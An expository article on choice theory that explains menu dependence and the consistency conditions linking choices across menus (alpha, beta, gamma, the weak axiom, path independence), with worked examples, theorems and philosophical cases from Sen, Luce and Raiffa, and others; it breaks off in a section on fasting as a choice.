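# Consistency conditions for choice when the menu affects what is chosen

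## What is a choice function, and what does it mean for the menu to affect choice?

Choice theory is a branch of economics and philosophy that describes agents by what they would choose from the sets of options they might face. An agent may be a person, a committee, a firm or a computer program. The theory's basic object is the choice function, a rule that assigns to each set of available options the option or options the agent would be prepared to take. Theorists have proposed several conditions that a choice function should meet for the agent to count as consistent. Together, the standard conditions require that a single ranking of the options account for all the agent's choices. An agent can fail this requirement because its preferences are circular. It can also fail because of menu dependence, which means that its choice between two options depends on whether a third is available.

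### Menus and choice functions

Let X be the set of options an agent might face. A menu is any non-empty subset of X, representing the options available in one choice. A choice function C assigns to every menu S a non-empty subset of S, written C(S). Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, give the example of a worker applying for jobs. A complete description of her behaviour includes both the job she would take if every job in the world were open to her and the one she would take from each shorter list of offers. Most of these choices are hypothetical, and nobody will ever observe them.

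The number of menus grows quickly with the number of options. Three options form four menus that offer a choice (the three pairs and the full set). Ten options form 1,013 such menus, of which only 45 are pairs. To predict an agent's choices from a modest number of trials, an observer therefore needs an assumption that links the agent's choices across menus. Consistency conditions are assumptions of this kind.

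C(S) may contain more than one option. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry, C(S) consists of the options that a deliberating agent has not ruled out. A diner who would be equally happy with the soup or the salad has both in her choice set, although she will eat only one of them. An observer sees only what an agent takes, not everything it would be prepared to take. Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva (2021) admit in *Inferential Choice Theory* that alert students tend to embarrass their teachers by asking how anyone could observe a whole set of acceptable options when each trial yields a single pick. Many textbooks avoid the question by using single-valued choice functions, which permit exactly one option from every menu. This is convenient, but it excludes indifference between distinct options from the start.

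Choice can also be deterministic or random. A deterministic agent has one fixed C(S) for each menu S, while a random agent has a probability of choosing each option in S, and these probabilities add up to one. In practice, when an agent's picks from the same menu vary, the cause may be indifference, occasional mistakes or real randomness in how the agent decides. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider how to recover a deterministic choice function from such data. Counting every option the agent ever picks would include its mistakes, but counting only the most frequent pick can exclude an option chosen 49 per cent of the time. Intermediate rules include every option picked at least some fixed fraction as often as the most frequent one, and they see no reason to expect one fraction to suit every context.

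### Preference, indifference and utility

An agent's pairwise preference is what it chooses when only two options are available. If it would take only x from {x, y}, it strictly prefers x to y. If it would be willing to take either, it is indifferent between them. It weakly prefers x to y if it strictly prefers x to y or is indifferent between them. Preferences are complete when, for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.

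How much completeness assumes depends on what preference means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) entry gives the example of comparing a world in which two more people learn to read with a world in which two more people reach the age of sixty. Someone may have no view about which is better, which is different from judging them equally good, but she will still pick one if she has to. So if preference simply means choice, and the agent must always choose, completeness holds automatically. If preference instead means a judgement about which option is better, completeness is a substantial assumption, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires it.

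The behavioural reading is attractive for machines because an observer can reconstruct preferences from what a machine chooses without claiming that they describe anything mental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences contrasts machines, plants and institutions with agents, such as humans, that have preferences as states of mind.

Suppose now that an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and also transitive, which means that if it weakly prefers x to y and y to z, it weakly prefers x to z. Then one can arrange the options in a line from best to worst, with ties where the agent is indifferent, and write a number beside each so that better options get higher numbers. Such an assignment of numbers is a utility function. It exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive, and it holds no information beyond the order. The numbers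 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as 100, 2 and −5. (To measure how strongly an agent prefers one option to another, one typically needs its choices among lotteries as well.)

Saying that an agent maximizes utility in this sense means only that, from each menu, the agent chooses the option with the highest number. It implies nothing about pleasure or welfare. Osborne and Rubinstein remark that a person who always chose whatever caused her the greatest pain would still be rational under this definition.

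### An example with three options

Consider an agent with a single-valued choice function over three options, a, b and c.

| Menu | What the agent takes | What the ranking a, b, c would give |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a | a |
| {b, c} | b | b |
| {a, c} | a | a |
| {a, b, c} | b | a |

When offered pairs, the agent chooses a over b, b over c, and a over c, so its pairwise preferences are transitive. But it takes b from the full menu {a, b, c}. An observer who had tested only pairs would give the options the utilities 3, 2 and 1 and would wrongly predict that the agent takes a. Adding c reverses the agent's choice between a and b, even though it would reject c in favour of either. No other utilities would fit both choices, because the choice from {a, b} requires a to have a higher number than b, while the choice from {a, b, c} requires the opposite.

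Menu dependence means that the menu affects how an agent compares the same options with each other. An agent can reasonably switch to a new option because it is the best, without changing how it compares the old ones.

With three options there are 24 single-valued choice functions, and Osborne and Rubinstein point out that only six of them are rationalizable, meaning that one ranking accounts for the choice from every menu. In six of the remaining 18, the pairwise preferences run in a circle, with a over b, b over c and c over a, or the reverse. In the other twelve, the pairwise preferences are transitive but the option they rank first is not chosen when all three are available, so a test that used only pairs would miss these cases.

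People sometimes choose like the agent in the table. Osborne and Rubinstein report an online experiment in which about 1,300 people answered each of two questions. The first question offered two cameras, one with an average rating of 9.1 and 6 megapixels, the other with a rating of 8.3 and 9 megapixels. The better-rated camera was chosen by 48 per cent and the 9-megapixel camera by 52 per cent. The second question added a camera with a rating of 8.1 and 7 megapixels, worse than the 9-megapixel camera on both counts. Only 2 per cent chose it, but the share of the 9-megapixel camera rose to 68 per cent and that of the better-rated camera fell to 30 per cent. If every participant had been choosing from a fixed ranking, the third camera could only have drawn people away from the other two, so neither share could have risen. The increase is much too large to be sampling error, so a fair number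 of these people must have preferred one of the first two cameras when offered only those, and the other when offered all three.

### Option set, order and wording

The camera experiment changed which options were present. When people talk about how options are "presented", they may also mean the order or description of the options, but only a change in the set of options can show menu dependence in the strict sense.

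A choice function can't take account of the order of the options, because {a, b} and {b, a} are the same set. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, observe that many choice problems nevertheless present the options as a list, for instance when someone buys a product online. They imagine a person who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in an alphabetical pile and takes the one on top. An observer who ignored the order of the pile would conclude that this person prefers A.

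Choices that depend on the order of the options can still be consistent across menus. Osborne and Rubinstein describe an employer who interviews candidates alphabetically and hires the first who is good enough, or the last one if nobody is. Herbert Simon called this procedure satisficing. Suppose the candidates are Adams, Baker, Clark and Davis, their qualities are −1, −2, 1 and 3, and a quality of zero or more is good enough. As long as the interviews stay alphabetical, she hires whoever on the shortlist comes first in the ranking Clark, Davis, Baker, Adams, so her choices show no menu dependence. Yet this ranking puts Clark above Davis, the better candidate, and she would hire Davis if she interviewed in reverse order.

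Choice can also change when the same menu is described differently, which economists call a framing effect. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's experiments, around 4,000 people chose between two roulettes, each with a 90 per cent chance of paying nothing. Roulette 1 also had a 6 per cent chance of winning $45, a 1 per cent chance of winning $30 and a 3 per cent chance of losing $15. Roulette 2 had a 7 per cent chance of winning $45, a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 and a 2 per cent chance of losing $15. About 51 per cent chose Roulette 1. The experimenters also offered the same two gambles in a table that split one outcome of each into two colours, so that the colours lined up and Roulette 2 was visibly at least as good on every colour. In this version, 93 per cent chose Roulette 2.

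An experimenter who adds an option to a list may also change the positions of the others, and she gives the agent more to read. A changed choice is evidence of menu dependence only if she can rule out these other explanations.

### Where the subject came from

The modern theory began in 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of consumer demand by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and starting from purchases alone. His basic postulate, the weak axiom of revealed preference, was that if a consumer buys one bundle of goods when she could have bought another, she never buys the other when she can afford the first. Bossert and Suzumura (2009) recount in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* that the project led back to utility, which Samuelson had not intended. By 1950 Hendrik Houthakker had extended the axiom to chains of choices and shown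 that the extended axiom implies the existence of a utility function.

Samuelson's menus were budgets, the sets of goods a consumer can afford at given prices. In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff, writing about how to select statistical decision rules, used a condition that applies to menus of any kind. It is now called the Chernoff condition, or condition α, and it concerns what happens when a menu shrinks. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959 that the theory becomes far simpler if the choice function covers every finite menu. Amartya Sen found in 1971 that covering the menus of two and three options is enough for much of that simplification, which is one reason so many arguments in this field need only three options.

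Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, credit Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa with the first counterexamples to these conditions, in 1957. Sen himself made the most direct attack in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). He called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused", arguing that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, which has exactly the form of the table above, a polite guest will not take the last apple. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the conditions have served both as standards that a rational agent ought to meet and as hypotheses about what agents actually do, so the hypotheses can still be tested even if one objects to the standards.

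### Software agents

Rubinstein and Salant consider treating the individual in an economic model as a robot that receives a description of a choice problem and returns one of the options. Saying that its choices fit a ranking would then be a statement about procedure, with no mental meaning. It would mean that the outcome is the same whether the robot faces the options all at once or in stages. The agent in the table lacks this property. It takes b when offered a, b and c together, but if someone first asks whether it wants c and it declines, it then chooses a over b.

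Rubinstein and Salant were making a point about people, but many software agents now fit the description literally. A shopping assistant selects from a page of products, a coding agent selects from a list of tools, and a planning program selects its next action from those available. Someone else usually writes the list. If the agent's choice between two products depends on whether a third is present, a seller may be able to steer it by listing a product the agent will never buy. Likewise, a developer who has compared the tools two at a time may still not know which one the agent will use when it sees them all.

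## How are transitivity, ordinality and menu invariance stated, and how do they fit together?

The agent in the table above takes a over b, b over c and a over c, yet it takes b when all three are available. To say exactly what has gone wrong, we need conditions that link an agent's choice from one menu to its choice from another. Choice theorists have proposed many such conditions, and five of them matter most. Below, S and T are menus, and an option is acceptable in a menu if it is in the agent's choice set for that menu.

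| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| α | If x ∈ S ⊆ T and x ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(S) | An acceptable option stays acceptable when other options disappear |
| β | If x, y ∈ C(S) and S ⊆ T, then x ∈ C(T) exactly when y ∈ C(T) | If two options are both acceptable in a menu, then in any larger menu both are acceptable or neither is |
| γ | If x ∈ C(S) and x ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(S ∪ T) | An option acceptable in each of two menus is acceptable in the menu that combines them |
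| Weak axiom of revealed preference | If S ⊆ T and C(T) ∩ S ≠ ∅, then C(S) = C(T) ∩ S | If a menu shrinks and some acceptable options survive, the survivors are exactly the acceptable options of the smaller menu |
| Path independence | C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)) | Choosing from each part of a menu, and then among the winners, gives the same result as choosing from the whole menu at once |

A rule that picks the tallest person in a group satisfies all five. If the tallest person in France lives in Lyon, she is also the tallest person in Lyon (α). If two people tie as the tallest in Lyon and one of them is the tallest in France, so is the other (β). Someone who is the tallest person in Lyon and the tallest teacher in France is the tallest in the combined group of Lyon residents and French teachers (γ). Picking the tallest person in each region of France, and then the tallest of those, gives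 the same result as picking from the whole country at once (path independence).

### The weak axiom and path independence

Samuelson wrote the weak axiom for a consumer who buys exactly one bundle from each budget. The version in the table applies to choice sets of any size and is equivalent to α and β together. To derive it from α and β, suppose that S is part of T and that some option x in S is acceptable in T. By α, every option in S that is acceptable in T is also acceptable in S, which gives half of the equation. For the other half, take any y that is acceptable in S. Since x is acceptable in both S and T, β implies that y is acceptable in T as well. Conversely, the weak axiom implies α and β.

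If an agent's choice function is single-valued, no menu has two acceptable options, so β holds trivially. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, shows that α is then equivalent to the weak axiom. An observer who sees one answer per menu, and treats it as the only acceptable one, therefore needs to check only α.

Path independence comes from Arrow's explanation of why social choices should be transitive. He wrote that the basic problem was "the independence of the final choice from the path to it". Plott (1973) turned this idea into a condition on choice functions and gave several axiomatizations of it. The agent from the first table violates the condition because it ends up with a different option when it faces the menu in stages.

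Economists who study hiring and matching markets often use path independence. Yokote, Hafalir and colleagues (2023) explain that a firm whose choices are not path independent may choose different contracts depending on the order in which it reviews them. Such a firm may regret rejecting an offer, and whoever controls the order can favour particular candidates. In this setting, C(S) is the set of everyone the firm hires from S, not a set of acceptable candidates from which it picks one. Suppose a firm with two vacancies ranks three applicants a, b and c in that order. It hires both applicants from any pair, and a and b from all three. Its hiring is path independent but violates γ, because it hires c from {a, c} and from {b, c} but not from {a, b, c}.

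Mark Aizerman and Andrew Malishevski proved in 1981 that path independence is equivalent to α plus the condition that removing only unacceptable options from a menu never makes another unacceptable option acceptable. This second condition marks the difference between a relation that merely avoids cycles and one that is transitive.

### From the conditions to a preference relation

Suppose an observer knows C(S) for every non-empty subset S of a finite set X. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) presents two theorems for this case. Sen proved in 1971 that α and γ both hold exactly when some fixed relation rationalizes the agent's choices. Arrow proved in 1959 that the weak axiom holds exactly when some complete and transitive ranking rationalizes them.

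One can prove both by defining a relation from the choices in two-option menus. In this relation, x is at least as good as y if x is acceptable in {x, y}, and x beats y if x is the only acceptable option there.

Together, α and γ imply that the acceptable options in any menu S are exactly the unbeaten ones, so a single relation determines what is acceptable in every menu. If x is acceptable in S, then by α it is also acceptable in each pair {x, y} contained in S, so no other option in S beats it. Conversely, if no option in S beats x, then x is acceptable in {x, y} for every y in S. Since S is the union of these pairs, repeated use of γ makes x acceptable in S.

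To complete Sen's theorem, suppose an agent chooses the options that nothing else on the menu beats, according to some fixed relation. Removing options from a menu cannot add one that beats x, so α holds. If no option in S beats x and no option in T beats x, then no option in S ∪ T beats x, so γ holds.

This argument requires only that the relation have no cycles of strict preference; it need not be transitive. If a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, every option in {a, b, c} would be beaten and the choice set would be empty. Brandt and Harrenstein give an example in which a beats c and c beats b, but a and b are both acceptable when offered as a pair. From all three, only a is unbeaten. These choices satisfy α and γ but not path independence. If a is compared with c first, a wins, and comparing a with b then leaves both acceptable.

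Arrow's theorem has β in place of γ. The relation is complete because every pair has at least one acceptable option. To show that it is transitive, suppose x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z. At least one option is acceptable from the menu {x, y, z}.

- If y is acceptable in {x, y, z}, then by α it is acceptable in {x, y}. So is x, by assumption, and β then makes x acceptable in {x, y, z}.
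- If z is acceptable in {x, y, z}, the same reasoning applied to {y, z} makes y acceptable in {x, y, z}, and the previous step makes x acceptable too.
- If neither is acceptable, x must be.

In every case x is acceptable in {x, y, z}. By α, x is also acceptable in {x, z}, so x is at least as good as z, as transitivity requires.

It remains to show that the agent takes the best options in each menu. If x is acceptable in S, then by α it is at least as good as everything else in S, as before. If x is at least as good as everything in S, let y be any acceptable option in S. Both x and y are acceptable in {x, y}, so x is acceptable in S by β. Conversely, an agent that takes the best options of a complete and transitive ranking satisfies α because a best option remains best when other options are removed. It satisfies β because two options that tie for best in one menu have the same rank, so anything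 ranked above one is ranked above the other.

The conditions are restrictive even with very few options. With three options there are 189 possible choice functions, since each of the three pairs has three possible choice sets and the full menu has seven. The following table shows how many of these functions satisfy each set of conditions.

| Conditions | What the agent does | Number out of 189 |
|---|---|---|
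| α and γ | Takes whatever is unbeaten, where "beats" has no cycles | 25 |
| γ and path independence | Takes whatever is unbeaten, where "beats" is also transitive | 19 |
| α and β | Takes the best options in a complete, transitive ranking, which may contain ties | 13 |
| α, with one acceptable option per menu | Takes the best option in a ranking without ties | 6 |

### Two agents that fail in different ways

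The agent from the first table takes b from {a, b, c} but not from {a, b}, which breaks α. It takes a from {a, b} and from {a, c} but not from {a, b, c}, which breaks γ. Its pairwise preferences are still transitive, so no number of questions about pairs would reveal either failure.

On three options, 18 single-valued choice functions fit no ranking, and all of them break α. The twelve with transitive pairwise preferences also break γ, because the option that wins both of its pairs loses when all three are present. The other six have circular pairwise preferences, so no option wins both of its pairs and γ is trivially satisfied. An agent with circular pairwise preferences would therefore pass a test of γ alone.

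The second agent has incomplete preferences. Let a be a teaching post that pays £42,000, c the same post at £40,000, and b a job at a law firm. She prefers a to c but cannot compare b with either. She is willing to choose any option unless she prefers another available option to it.

| Menu | Acceptable options |
|---|---|
| {a, b} | a, b |
| {b, c} | b, c |
| {a, c} | a |
| {a, b, c} | a, b |

Her choices satisfy α and γ because a single fixed relation generates them. They also satisfy path independence but break β. Both b and c are acceptable in {b, c}, but in {a, b, c} b is still acceptable and c is not.

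It is hard to see this as a mistake, since the better-paid teaching post gives her a reason to drop the worse-paid one but not the law job. β would be sensible if she thought b and c equally good, because anything better than c would then have to be better than b, but she doesn't think they are equally good. As Tyson observes, the full ranking condition presupposes completeness, so anyone who treats β as a requirement of rationality must also require completeness, at least for agents that take whatever is unbeaten.

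Bossert and Suzumura distinguish two readings of "choosing the best". A greatest option is at least as good as everything else on the menu, while a maximal option is one that nothing else on the menu beats. The two are the same when preferences are complete. In {a, b}, however, this agent has two maximal options and no greatest one, so a rule that allowed only greatest options would leave her nothing to choose.

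Her choices do not show that her preferences are incomplete. An observer who infers her preferences from her choices between pairs will record that a and b are equally good, that b and c are equally good, and that a is better than c. This relation is complete, since she finds something acceptable in every pair, but its indifference is not transitive. If the observer sees only one pick per menu, the picks may even form a cycle, such as b from {a, b}, c from {b, c} and a from {a, c}, although her preferences contain no cycle.

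The two agents illustrate two ways the weak axiom can fail. Schenone (2023) points out in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* that the axiom guarantees both that the revealed relation is complete and transitive and that it accounts for the choices. When the axiom fails, at least one of these guarantees is lost, but we cannot tell which from the failure alone. He therefore replaces the axiom with two axioms, one for each guarantee. If we infer preferences from choices between pairs, the agent in the first table has a ranking that does not account for its choice from {a, b, c}. The job applicant has a relation that accounts for all her choices but is not a ranking.

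### When some menus are missing

The theorems above assume that the observer knows the agent's choice from every menu. Suppose instead that she has only seen the agent choose from three pairs, taking a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. Conditions α, β and the weak axiom all concern cases where one menu contains another, and none of these pairs contains another. The agent therefore satisfies all three conditions, yet no ranking fits its choices.

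If the agent faced {a, b, c}, any option it chose would be one it had rejected in one of the pairs, so α would fail. Tyson quotes the philosopher Hans Herzberger's complaint that choice functions like this one satisfy rationality conditions only because of "gaps that cannot be filled". Herzberger thought such consistency should not earn credit in a theory of rationality.

Samuelson ran into the same difficulty with consumers, because the only menus in his theory were budgets. According to Bossert and Suzumura, Hugh Rose showed in 1958 that the weak axiom guarantees a transitive revealed preference when there are only two goods. David Gale showed in 1960 that it does not with three or more. Those cases need Houthakker's longer axiom, usually called the strong axiom of revealed preference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences*, Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff (2017)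 state its simplest case: if the agent takes x when y is available, and takes y from another menu when z is available, then it never takes z and rejects x from a menu that contains both. The circular agent's choices from the three pairs alone would violate this axiom.

They add that the strong axiom is equivalent to the weak one, and to α and β, once the observer has every menu of up to three options. This is because the argument for transitivity in the proof above uses only pairs and triples. Ten options give 45 pairs and 120 triples, so 165 of the 1,013 menus would be enough to establish a transitive ranking. The agent could still depart from the ranking on larger menus, for example by taking the best of any two or three options but the second best of any four or more. An observer who predicts its choices from larger menus assumes that α and β still hold there, which her data on small menus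 cannot confirm.

An agent with cyclic preferences can also satisfy the conditions in full if some menus are left out. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) give the example of 100 delegates who must divide a national budget and have four proposals. By majority vote A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 55 to 45, so every proposal on the menu {A, B, C} loses to another. Brandl and Brandt instead use menus that also include weighted averages of the proposals. One average beats another if a randomly drawn delegate is more likely to prefer the proposal drawn from it, where the weights in each average are the probabilities of drawing each proposal. Under this rule, no alternative beats the average that gives one sixth to A, one sixth to B and two thirds to C.

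Choices made in this way satisfy both contraction consistency (α) and expansion consistency (γ), even though the relation behind them contains the cycle from A to B to C and back. This does not contradict Sen's theorem, which applies when the agent can face every finite menu. In the budget example, a menu that contains two proposals must also contain every mixture of them, so the agent never faces the menu {A, B, C}. Whether α and γ rule out cycles therefore depends on which menus the agent can face.

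### Two meanings of "ordinality"

Writers on choice use "ordinality" for two different requirements. In *The Concept of a Genuine Preference*, Adrian Piper uses it for an ordering condition taken from Leonard Savage, which concerns whether preferences are transitive and asymmetric, so an agent with circular preferences violates it. Economists more often use the word to contrast ordinal with cardinal utility, and then it requires that choice depend only on how the options rank, not on how far apart they are. Since transitivity and completeness already have their own names, it is clearer to keep "ordinality" for this second requirement.

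Suppose an agent's choices depend on a utility function u. Those choices are ordinal if replacing u with any strictly increasing function of u, such as its cube, would leave every choice set the same. An agent that always takes the option with the highest utility meets this condition, because the same option still has the highest utility after the change.

An agent might accept any option whose utility is within ten points of the best one available. If a, b and c have utilities 100, 95 and 88, it accepts both options from {a, b} and from {b, c}, but only a from {a, c}. From {a, b, c} it accepts a and b. This rule is not ordinal, because utilities of 3, 2 and 1 give the same ranking but would lead the agent to accept every option in each menu.

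It also makes the same choices as the job applicant in the previous example. The relation "exceeds by more than ten points" is fixed and has no cycles, so α and γ hold, but β fails because small differences can add up to a large one. Nobody could tell from the choices whether the agent has gaps in its preferences or a complete set of utilities and a tolerance for small differences.

The economists John Hicks and Roy Allen argued in 1934 for removing cardinal utility from economics to free the subject from hedonistic psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the tools for representing magnitudes of preference came from Frank Ramsey in 1926 and from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. They still treated preference as the basic notion and derived the numbers from it.

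The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose three prizes have utilities of 10, 6 and 0. A coin toss between the best and the worst has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers to get the middle prize for certain. Squaring the prizes' utilities gives 100, 36 and 0. The prizes still rank in the same order, but the coin toss now has an expected utility of 50, so the agent prefers it to the middle prize. Squaring the expected utilities of the two options instead turns 5 and 6 into 25 and 36, which leaves the choice unchanged.

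Expected utility theory is therefore ordinal with respect to gambles, which are the options the agent chooses between, and cardinal with respect to outcomes. The utility of 6 means that the agent would be indifferent between the middle prize and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best prize and a 40 per cent chance of the worst. Multiplying all the outcome utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not affect any choice, but most other changes will alter some choice between gambles. An agent that maximizes expected utility still has a complete and transitive ranking of gambles, so it satisfies α and β on menus of gambles. An objection to strengths of preference is therefore not a reason to expect inconsistent choices.

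### A rule that uses only ranks and depends on the menu

A rule can ignore strengths of preference and still be affected by irrelevant options. The Borda count, a voting method, is an example. Each voter ranks the candidates and gives zero points to the last, one to the second-to-last, and so on up the ranking. The candidate with the most points wins. A single agent can use the same method by treating several criteria as voters.

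Suppose an agent ranks three options, a, b and c, on five criteria. The order is a, b, c on three criteria and b, c, a on the other two.

| Option | Points on the first three criteria | Points on the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 + 2 + 2 | 0 + 0 | 6 |
| b | 1 + 1 + 1 | 2 + 2 | 7 |
| c | 0 + 0 + 0 | 1 + 1 | 2 |

From the full menu, the agent chooses b. With only a and b available, a is ahead on three criteria and b on two, so the agent chooses a. It also chooses a over c, by three criteria to two, and b over c, by five to none. The agent in the first table makes the same choices.

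Option c is worse than b on every criterion, but its presence affects how b compares with a. On each of the last two criteria, c ranks between b and a, which raises b's lead over a from one point to two. On each of the first three, c ranks last, and a's lead over b stays at one point. The rule doesn't use any information about how much better one option is than another, so it is ordinal with respect to the criteria, but it still breaks α and γ.

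Other ways of assigning points have the same problem as Borda's. Brandt and Harrenstein consider a condition under which the set of chosen options can change only if the menu loses one of those options. They report that every scoring rule, or voting method that awards points by position in the ranking, violates this condition.

A rule can also use strengths of preference without depending on the menu. Suppose the agent gave each option a fixed mark out of ten on every criterion and added up the marks. The ranking would depend on the size of the gaps within each criterion, but the totals would not change when c left the menu, so the agent would have a single ranking and would satisfy α and β. Other rules use strengths of preference and do depend on the menu, such as minimax regret, which compares each option with the best one available in each state of the world.

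### Menu-independent preferences and menu-independent choices

So far, menu dependence has meant a pattern in choices. In 1997 Sen distinguished this pattern from menu dependence in the preferences behind the choices. An agent's preferences are menu-independent if it compares any two options in the same way whatever else is available. Its choice function is menu-independent if one fixed relation could account for its choices from every menu, whether or not the agent uses that relation.

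If an agent takes the best available options according to its preferences, menu-independent preferences imply a menu-independent choice function. The converse is false. Suppose an agent prefers b to c when only those two are available, but ranks the three options a, c, b when a is also available. It takes a from every menu that contains a, and b from {b, c}. The fixed ranking a, b, c would produce the same choices, so the choice function, which gives only the top-ranked options in each menu, doesn't reveal the reversal between b and c. An observer could detect it by asking the agent to rank all the options in each menu.

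So if an agent of this kind violates α or γ, that is good evidence that its preferences depend on the menu, but satisfying both conditions doesn't prove that its preferences are fixed. Violating β is weaker evidence, because the job applicant violated it even though her preferences never changed.

The philosopher Edward McClennen combined the requirements in what he called the context-free weak ordering principle. "Weak ordering" means that preferences form a complete and transitive ranking, with ties allowed, and "context-free" means that the ranking of two options does not depend on what else is on the menu. An agent that satisfies the principle and chooses the best available options will satisfy α and β. Rawling (1997) reports that many theorists regard the principle as a cornerstone of rational choice theory, and that McClennen considered it one of the two principles on which the whole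 theory rests. Despite his objections to internal consistency, Sen described a version of context freedom as "a very basic requirement of rational choice". Rawling himself thought the principle was controversial.

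## When is it reasonable to let the menu matter?

Someone who takes x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z} violates α, but she has not necessarily made a mistake. Acts, unlike statements, cannot contradict each other by themselves. We find a contradiction only if we read her first choice as a judgement that x is better than y and her second as a judgement that y is better than x, and that reading assumes something about what she is trying to do.

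This is why Sen held that nobody can call choices consistent without looking beyond them to aims, values or norms. If the chooser is trying to pick the tallest person in each group, one of her two choices must be wrong, but good manners may explain both if x is taking nothing and y and z are apples. Sen (2012), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, granted that there are still practical reasons for using the conditions, but thought any attempt to defend them without an external reference was "bound to be flawed".

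The consistency conditions are still useful on Sen's view. Once we know what an agent wants, we can work out whether its aims ever give it a reason to vary its choices with the menu, and treat violations without such a reason as errors. Philosophers and economists have proposed several such reasons, some much better than others.

### What the menu reveals

Luce and Raiffa's diner is in an unfamiliar restaurant that offers steak or fish. He orders fish, because a mediocre kitchen can ruin a steak. The waiter then tells him that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and he changes his order to steak, since in his experience only good restaurants serve such things. Steak is acceptable on the longer menu but not on the shorter one, so α fails. If he dislikes frog's legs and snails, γ fails as well, because he would choose fish when it is paired with any one of the other dishes, but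 not from the full menu.

The diner still likes a good steak best, then fish, then a bad steak. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this menu-dependent information, and distinguish it from menu-dependent criteria, where the standard for judging an option itself refers to the menu. The standard for a good steak does not refer to frog's legs. So if the diner had already read a reliable review of the restaurant, he would have learned nothing new from the extra dishes and should have ordered the same dish from both menus. An observer can test this explanation by giving the agent the information in some other way and checking whether the agent's choice still depends on the menu.

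Information can also make an option less attractive. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) retell Sen's story of a person whom a distant acquaintance invites to tea. She would accept an invitation to tea alone, but she stays at home when the acquaintance also offers cocaine. She ranks tea in a house without cocaine first, staying at home second, and tea in a house with cocaine third. She learns from the second offer that accepting would mean having tea in a house with cocaine.

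*Intransitive Choices Based on Transitive Preferences* (Kirchsteiger and Puppe, 1996) extends the restaurant story to three evenings in three restaurants. A visitor ranks good steak first, then frog's legs, then salmon, then bad steak, and she treats frog's legs on the menu as a sign of a good kitchen. Each restaurant offers two dishes, and she chooses salmon over steak, frog's legs over salmon, and steak over frog's legs. Her choices form a cycle even though her preferences are transitive.

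They also prove a general result about an agent who does not know the quality of x, y and z, and so is unsure which of the six possible rankings is right. The agent's probabilities for the six rankings may differ slightly from menu to menu. Assume that a fixed rule maps these probabilities to a single choice, and that it picks x over y whenever the agent is certain that x is better. Then, however small a difference in beliefs we allow between menus, some beliefs within that limit will produce a cycle.

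For example, an agent might act on whichever ranking it thinks most likely. Suppose it gives about one third each to the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy, but every menu raises one of them to 34 per cent and leaves the others at 33. If {x, y} makes xyz most likely, the agent takes x from that menu. If {y, z} makes yzx most likely, it takes y, and if {x, z} makes zxy most likely, it takes z. If its probabilities were the same for every menu, it would use one ranking throughout.

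The theorem shows only that some beliefs lead to cycles. An agent that was 90 per cent confident in xyz would not change its choices because of a one-point shift. And if an agent maximizes expected utility, slight differences in belief can produce a cycle only among options that it values almost equally, so it loses little by cycling. The result matters more to an observer, who cannot see the agent's beliefs. Inspecting the food would not help her, since the two steaks might be equally good and the visitor wrong about one of them. A cycle among options of similar value to the agent is therefore weak evidence that its preferences are intransitive.

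Information is the least controversial reason for menu dependence, because the agent is using evidence. But it justifies a change of choice only when the menu really is evidence. Suppose diners order steak when they see frog's legs on the menu, because they take frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen. A bad restaurant that knew this could list frog's legs to sell steak, and the listing would not be evidence of quality.

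### Norms about choosing

Sen's polite guest takes nothing if the basket holds one apple, but takes an apple if it holds two. An apple is acceptable in the larger menu but not in the smaller one, so α fails. Taking nothing is acceptable when either apple is there alone but not when both are, so γ fails too. She already knows enough about the apples, and learning more would not change her choices, because her rule is about what she leaves for others.

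Another of Sen's guests likes cake but will not take the largest slice. Offered a small and a medium slice, she takes the small one, but if there is also a large slice, she takes the medium one. An observer who offered her only pairs would see her take the smaller slice every time and would conclude that she prefers less cake, when she actually wants as much as politeness allows.

People also weigh norms against other things, such as how much they want something. Bhattacharyya and colleagues imagine a guest who loves mangoes and has not had one for five years. He might take the last mango from the tray even though he would leave the last pear. His choices could then satisfy α for mangoes and violate it for pears, even though his manners have not changed.

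The case for menu dependence is strong here as long as there is a good reason to follow the norm. Without that condition, appealing to a norm could excuse any choice. Bossert and Suzumura represent a norm as a list of menus and the options that an agent must not take from each. They place no restrictions on the list, though they say they are not recommending every possible norm. The agent in the first table, which takes a from {a, b} and b from {a, b, c}, could be following a norm against taking a when c is present, but unless someone can say what that norm is for, citing it only restates the agent's pattern of choice.

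### Having had a choice

A person who is fasting may eat as little as one who is starving, but she could have eaten. Suppose she is fasting as a protest. If she can have a full meal or nothing, she takes nothing. If she can have only a crust or nothing, she eats the crust, because going hungry would then serve no purpose. If she had to eat either the crust or the meal, she would eat the meal.

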